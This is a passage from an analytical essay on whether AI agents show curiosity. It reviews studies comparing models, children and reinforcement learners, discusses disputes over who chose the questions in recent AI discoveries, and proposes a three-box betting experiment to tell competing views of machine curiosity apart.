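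Whether a model seems curious also depends a great deal on the setting and the agent people build around it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks almost inert in the potion game, but island agents running on the same model made up games and varied them, though less than agents running on Opus 4.7 did. The island agents could write programs and keep notes, and their instructions described them as curious. In the potion game, the model had to answer each question with a single choice.

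Based on their results, Molinaro and colleagues warn about systems such as SENSEI, which assume that a language model has absorbed people's sense of what is worth pursuing. The potion game is a reason to check that assumption, though models that don't pursue what is interesting when choosing for themselves may still judge it well when asked.

### Children and adults in an open world

Crafter, a game that resembles Minecraft, leaves much more room to explore than six potions do. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 with artificial agents in this game. The people played for up to 20 minutes without seeing a score or being told what to aim for. The agents were reinforcement learners, not language models. They trained for a million steps on a reward for visiting varied states, for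 information gain, or for success at the game itself.

The researchers calculated three quantities for every player: the variety of states visited, information gain and empowerment. People who scored higher on any of them tended to get further in the game. Among children, variety and empowerment tracked progress more closely than information gain did. In both people and agents, variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues interpret this as players seeking novelty at first and control later.

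If they are right, a curious machine may need a reward that changes as it learns, or more than one reward. But the evidence is correlational and the sample is small. Progress in Crafter brings tools that let a player do more, so higher empowerment could be a result of progress instead of its cause. The measure of information gain was also rough. It depended on the average novelty of the observed changes, so its weaker link with children's progress doesn't show that learning mattered less to them.

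People also needed far less experience than the agents, possibly because people arrive with goals. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough for analysis while playing, those who spent more of that talk stating goals achieved more. The researchers call this finding exploratory. The island agents also stated goals in words, which the reinforcement learners in Crafter couldn't do.

### Asking the models themselves

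In *Why Did Apple Fall*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models a standard curiosity questionnaire, which asks people to rate 24 statements about themselves from 1 to 7. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave itself a 7 every time on statements about enjoying new knowledge and experiences, while people average about 5. Every model rated itself lower on thrill-seeking than people do.

The researchers compared the questionnaire answers with behaviour in three simple games. In one, the model guessed a word with missing letters and could choose to see the answer. In another, set in an imaginary submarine, it chose between a window with a known fish and a window with an unpredictable one. In the third, the experimenters counted how many questions the model asked while chatting with a stranger played by another model. Behaviour in the games roughly matched the answers, showing more curiosity about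 information and other people than about risky surprises.

Wang and colleagues still conclude that the models have no intrinsic curiosity, mainly because a short description, such as "a curious student" or a human without emotions, greatly changed a model's answers to the questionnaire. These changes show that a model's self-reports are poor evidence. They are less convincing as proof that the model lacks any tendency of its own, since a curious actor could also answer a questionnaire as an incurious person. On the island, removing the description of the agent as curious did not clearly change the range of things it did. The two studies used very different models, but they suggest that a description can affect a model's self-reports more than its behavior.

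The behavioural games have their own weakness, because a model gives up nothing to look. A model that chooses to see the missing word may only be following a habit of finishing things. Pigeons and starlings provide stronger evidence because they give up food for information. The study also predates current agents. Its most capable models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Wang and colleagues found a practical use for imitated curiosity. When they told GPT-4o-mini to ask itself questions such as "why" and "what if", its score on a test of finding hidden evidence in a text rose from 38% to 45%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning raised it to 43%. The self-questioning answers were about twice as long, which may account for the two-point difference. The questions were also about the model's own reasoning, so it could not learn anything new about the world by asking them.

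### Who chose the question

AI systems have recently made discoveries far more important than how to throw a block onto a platform. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). These results show what a model can do when people give it a question. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*).

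The model therefore made progress on roughly one problem in eleven. It had to work out its own approach to each, which may have involved choosing many smaller questions. But somebody else had posed the problems, and OpenAI had decided the model should work on them. By the standard of Amayuelas and colleagues, this could at most be task-driven curiosity.

In another case, people dispute who chose the question. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, 2026) reports an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He said that a team there had already made essentially the same finding and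 had shared the unpublished work with Claude.

Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. The likelier explanation, in Mestre's view, was that people had steered the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them, according to The New York Times (2026) in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

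Whether this case is evidence of curiosity depends more on the agents' instructions than on who found the enzymes first. If people told the agents which kind of system to look for, they carried out a large and skilful search for a target someone else had chosen. If they were given only the databases and a general request to find something interesting, they chose the target themselves, and this would be among the best evidence so far that a model can pick a question worth asking. The published dispute doesn't settle which account is closer to the truth.

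Neither case shows that models can't choose questions. A company that wants to demonstrate its model's abilities has good reason to give it problems people already care about, because anyone can then see that the answers matter. When a model makes up its own question, someone also has to judge whether the question was any good. The island agents did choose their own questions, and the one about mid-air throws was useful for reaching the Spire. But the experimenters scored only what the agents could do afterwards, so we can't tell from the results whether the agents chose better questions than they would have by chance.

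## Experiments that would tell the views apart

The island agents looked curious when they tested their guesses about mid-air throws, but their behaviour could have had at least four causes. Their instructions may have prompted it. The agents may have imitated what a person would do on an island, because their model was trained on human writing. Training on ordinary tasks may have taught them to explore because exploring often helps, or they may have a drive to learn. All four would look the same to an observer, so an experiment has to change one possible cause at a time.

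Instructions are the easiest influence to remove. To check for the influence of familiar stories, Molinaro and colleagues reworded their potion game. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate during free choice rose from 7% to 45% when they replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, and to 17% when they used invented words. GPT-5 kept repeating one goal in every version, and telling it to act like one of the human participants barely changed its score in the surprise test. Testing a model with only one wording can therefore be badly misleading, although the wording can make little difference for some models.

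A stricter check for imitation would use the difference between what people and models know. Suppose a box shows the digits of π, starting from the hundredth. Most people would see a puzzle, but a model that has memorised the digits has nothing to learn from them. A model that imitates people would keep looking, while one that follows its own learning would move on.

### Tests for parts of a curious agent

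Amayuelas and colleagues propose a behavioural test for each of their first four commitments, for use on systems whose workings are hidden inside a network:

- **Predicting the environment (C1):** Before acting, the agent predicts the outcome, and the experimenters compare this with what happens.
- **Updating from interaction (C2):** The agent sees a controlled set of observations. Its errors on other cases must then fall by more than those of a control agent that didn't see them.
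- **Acting to learn (C3):** Among actions that are about equally useful for the task, the agent must prefer the more informative one. The preference must disappear when the experimenters switch off the intrinsic signal.
- **Retaining the improvement (C4):** The better predictions must survive a reset that clears the context but keeps the agent's lasting memory. They must not survive a reset that wipes both.

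The control agent matters because a model's predictions can improve for other reasons, such as remembering something from pretraining. The C3 test is hard to apply to an ordinary language model, which has no separate curiosity signal to switch off. Experimenters could instead train two copies of a model that differ only in whether training rewarded learning. For C4, wiping an agent's memory means deleting its notes if it keeps notes, or restoring its old weights if it changes them.

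Amayuelas and colleagues say that passing their behavioural tests shows that a system behaves as the commitments require, but not how it does so. They offer no such test for the fifth commitment, which is that the system chooses what to investigate.

Dupoux and colleagues suggest testing the parts of their design separately and then together. Their unit tests would measure how many examples System A needs to recognise new things, how many attempts System B needs to adapt to a task with rare rewards, and how efficiently System M switches between ways of learning when the environment keeps changing. Integration tests would compare the whole agent with people, perhaps by counting the attempts it needs to learn a new video game or the hours of exposure it needs to learn a language as well as a child does.

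Most of these tests measure ability rather than motive, since an agent could learn a language very quickly from recordings an engineer chose for it. The test of System M comes closest to measuring motive, because the agent has to notice for itself when to start exploring again.

### What people will pay to know

Psychologists have had to separate the same motives in people. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016) gave people a series of lotteries, each with an even chance of winning 20 cents. While they waited for each result, five cards turned over one by one. People could choose a set that revealed whether they had won, or a set that looked the same but was random. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, which came out of any winnings.

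People usually took the information when it was free, and at every price they sometimes bought it, giving up about 3% of their available winnings for it. Someone who cared only about money would have had no preference when it was free and would never have paid for it. In a later experiment, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023, *When knowledge hurts*) found that people will even accept pain to learn the result of a coin flip early.

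But people may pay to end the suspense rather than to learn. A model in which people dislike prolonged uncertainty best fitted the choices of 37 of the 40 participants in Bennett and colleagues' study. Ajuwon and colleagues recommend testing whether animals also seek information unrelated to rewards. Such a test would avoid this problem.

The Horizon Task varies whether new information is useful by changing how many choices people have left. As *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes it, people first make some forced choices between two slot machines, which controls what they know about each. They then get either one free choice or six. If they get only one, they can't use anything they learn from it. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* reports that people choose the less familiar machine more often when they have six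 choices left. Their choices when they have only one left serve as a baseline for how much they like or dislike the unknown in general.

An experiment also needs something unlearnable to show whether people seek surprise or progress. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), people guessed what four families of cartoon monsters like to eat. Three families followed rules, and the fourth was random. Everyone earned a dollar however well they did. People free to choose any family spent 23% of their turns on the random one, about what you'd expect by chance. People told to learn about all four and expect a test spent 37% of their turns on it.

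So an instruction to learn can lead people towards noise. People whose choices mostly followed their own progress wasted less time on noise than people whose choices mostly followed their error rate. About 64% of the first group mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the second.

### Three boxes

Researchers could combine these controls in one game. An agent bets ten times on whether a light will turn red or green. Each correct bet earns 10 points, and the agent finds out its score only at the end. It can also look into three boxes up to 20 times in total, and it loses 1 point per look. Each look shows the next card in that box, which is red or green.

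- In the *useful box*, the cards repeat a hidden cycle of four colours, and the light follows the same cycle.
- In the *useless box*, the cards repeat a different cycle of four, which has no effect on anything else.
- In the *noise box*, every card is random.

The agent knows all of this except the two cycles. Each game has new cycles, so remembering old ones doesn't help. The agent gets its looks before the first bet in half the games and after the last bet in the other half.

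The first four looks into the useful box provide one bit of information each and raise the expected winnings from 50 points to 100. The first four looks into the useless box also provide one bit each but never earn anything. The agent learns nothing from further looks into either box or from any look into the noise box. The table shows what three ideal agents would do. The second values each bit it learns at 2 points, and the third values each bit of surprisal at 2 points.

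| What the agent values | Looks before the first bet | Looks after the last bet |
|---|---|---|
| Points only | 4 useful | None |
| Points and learning | 4 useful, 4 useless | 4 useful, 4 useless |
| Points and surprise | All 20, at least 12 of them noise | All 20, at least 12 of them noise |

The most revealing choice is whether the agent spends points to open the useless box after the last bet. By then, an agent that wants to know how its bets went, like the people in the lottery, might still open the useful box, but the useless box has no information about the bets. Opening a box has to use up points, because an agent that cared only about points might open a free one for no particular reason. An agent that opens boxes out of habit would have no reason to stop after four cards.

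Researchers should run every version with and without an instruction to be curious. An agent that pays for the useless box only when told to be curious may just be following the instruction. They should also keep similar games out of the agent's training, because an agent trained on them might only be repeating what training rewarded.

### What each view predicts

The basic game can separate the first two views, but it needs additions to test the other two. To test whether a learner has to keep changing its weights, the game could use cards showing pictures from a family whose shared features are hard to describe in words. Over hundreds of games, an agent that retained what it learned about the family would need fewer looks to predict the next picture. To test the objection to fixed objectives, the game could contain a regularity that nobody mentions, such as a look costing less after two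 looks into the noise box.

The predictions in this table are inferences from each view's arguments, and no one on any side has endorsed them. They all assume that nobody tells the agent to be curious.

| View | Before the first bet | After the last bet | Comparison that would support the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new objective is enough | A frozen model trained with a reward for learning pays for both patterned boxes and avoids noise | It still pays for both | A copy trained without that reward doesn't pay for the useless box |
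| Ordinary rewards are enough | A frozen model trained on varied tasks pays for the useful box | It pays for nothing, unless seeking information has become an end in itself | Models trained on longer and more varied tasks seek more information |
| The train-then-freeze recipe has to go | Frozen and continually learning agents may do equally well at first | The same | Over hundreds of games, only the agent that changes its weights keeps getting better at learning the pictures |
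| Optimising a fixed objective is the obstacle | Agents with a fixed objective may do well | The same | An agent from an open-ended search finds the unmentioned regularity more often |

The second view is the hardest to test because it allows two different results after the last bet. Its defenders should say in advance which result they expect from each kind of training.

A few late looks would be only weak evidence that the agent sought information for its own sake, since Rentschler and Roberts's bandit agent explored even without credit for later rewards. Further training on points alone wouldn't settle the matter either, since gradient descent could remove either a drive or a habit that lost points. The evidence would be stronger if the agent reliably looked into the useless box, stopped once it knew the cycle, and ignored the noise.

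### What would count against each side

If even one neural network trained by gradient descent passes, deep learning suffices for the kind of curiosity the game measures. But no number of failures can refute the claim that it suffices, because someone can always propose another reward or a larger model. To make the claim refutable, its defenders would have to set limits, for example by naming five rewards, a computing budget and a deadline.

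Failure within those limits would count against them, especially if a system built differently passed with similar resources. Without that comparison, the failure might only show that the problem is hard for any approach. Agents might fail by spending resources on noise, or by seeking information only in games that resemble the ones they trained on.

The claim that a new paradigm is needed has the opposite weakness, because one success within the current paradigm would refute it. If a frozen model passed every version of the game without instructions, critics of the recipe would have to give up their claim that such a model can't act on a drive to learn. They could still argue that it couldn't keep learning for years, and critics of fixed objectives could say that people had chosen the boxes. Both objections are reasonable, but they would be more convincing if the critics raised them before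 the result and said what longer or more open test they would accept.

### Agreeing on the meaning first

Even after a clear result, both sides could say they were right if they can choose what "paradigm" means afterwards. Suppose the only agent that passes is a neural network that keeps updating its weights by gradient descent as it plays. If "paradigm" means the tools, such as neural networks and gradient descent, deep learning suffices. If it means training a network and then freezing its weights, a new paradigm was needed. If it means maximising expected reward, the answer depends on whether the agent did that.

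Researchers already use "paradigm" in different senses. Dupoux and colleagues first describe the dominant paradigm as the scaling up of text-based language models, a definition that excludes the curious Atari agents of 2018. They soon also use "paradigms" for kinds of machine learning, such as self-supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Rentschler and Roberts call their result a potential paradigm shift, although they got it by training an existing language model, Llama 3.2, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015.

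People can stretch the term "deep learning" in the same way. If a network proposes hypotheses and a hand-written program calculates which experiment is most informative, one side can credit the network and the other can credit the program.

Both sides can fix this by writing down, before the experiment, which sense of "paradigm" they mean, which parts the agent may contain, and which result would change their minds. Ajuwon and colleagues describe how researchers studying animal memory handled a similar problem. Psychologists had defined episodic memory, the ability to revisit past events, partly in terms of conscious experience, which nobody could test in a bird. Clayton and Dickinson instead tested whether scrub jays remembered what food they had hidden, where, and when. The jays did, and the researchers called this "episodic-like" memory, a term that left open what the birds experienced.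 Others could then test other species against the same criteria.

Researchers on both sides could define "curiosity-like" behaviour just as narrowly. They might require an uninstructed agent to pay for the useless box after the last bet in at least 80% of games, stop looking within two looks of knowing the cycle, and use less than a tenth of its looks on noise. They could argue about these thresholds before the experiment, when nobody would know which side a stricter one would help.
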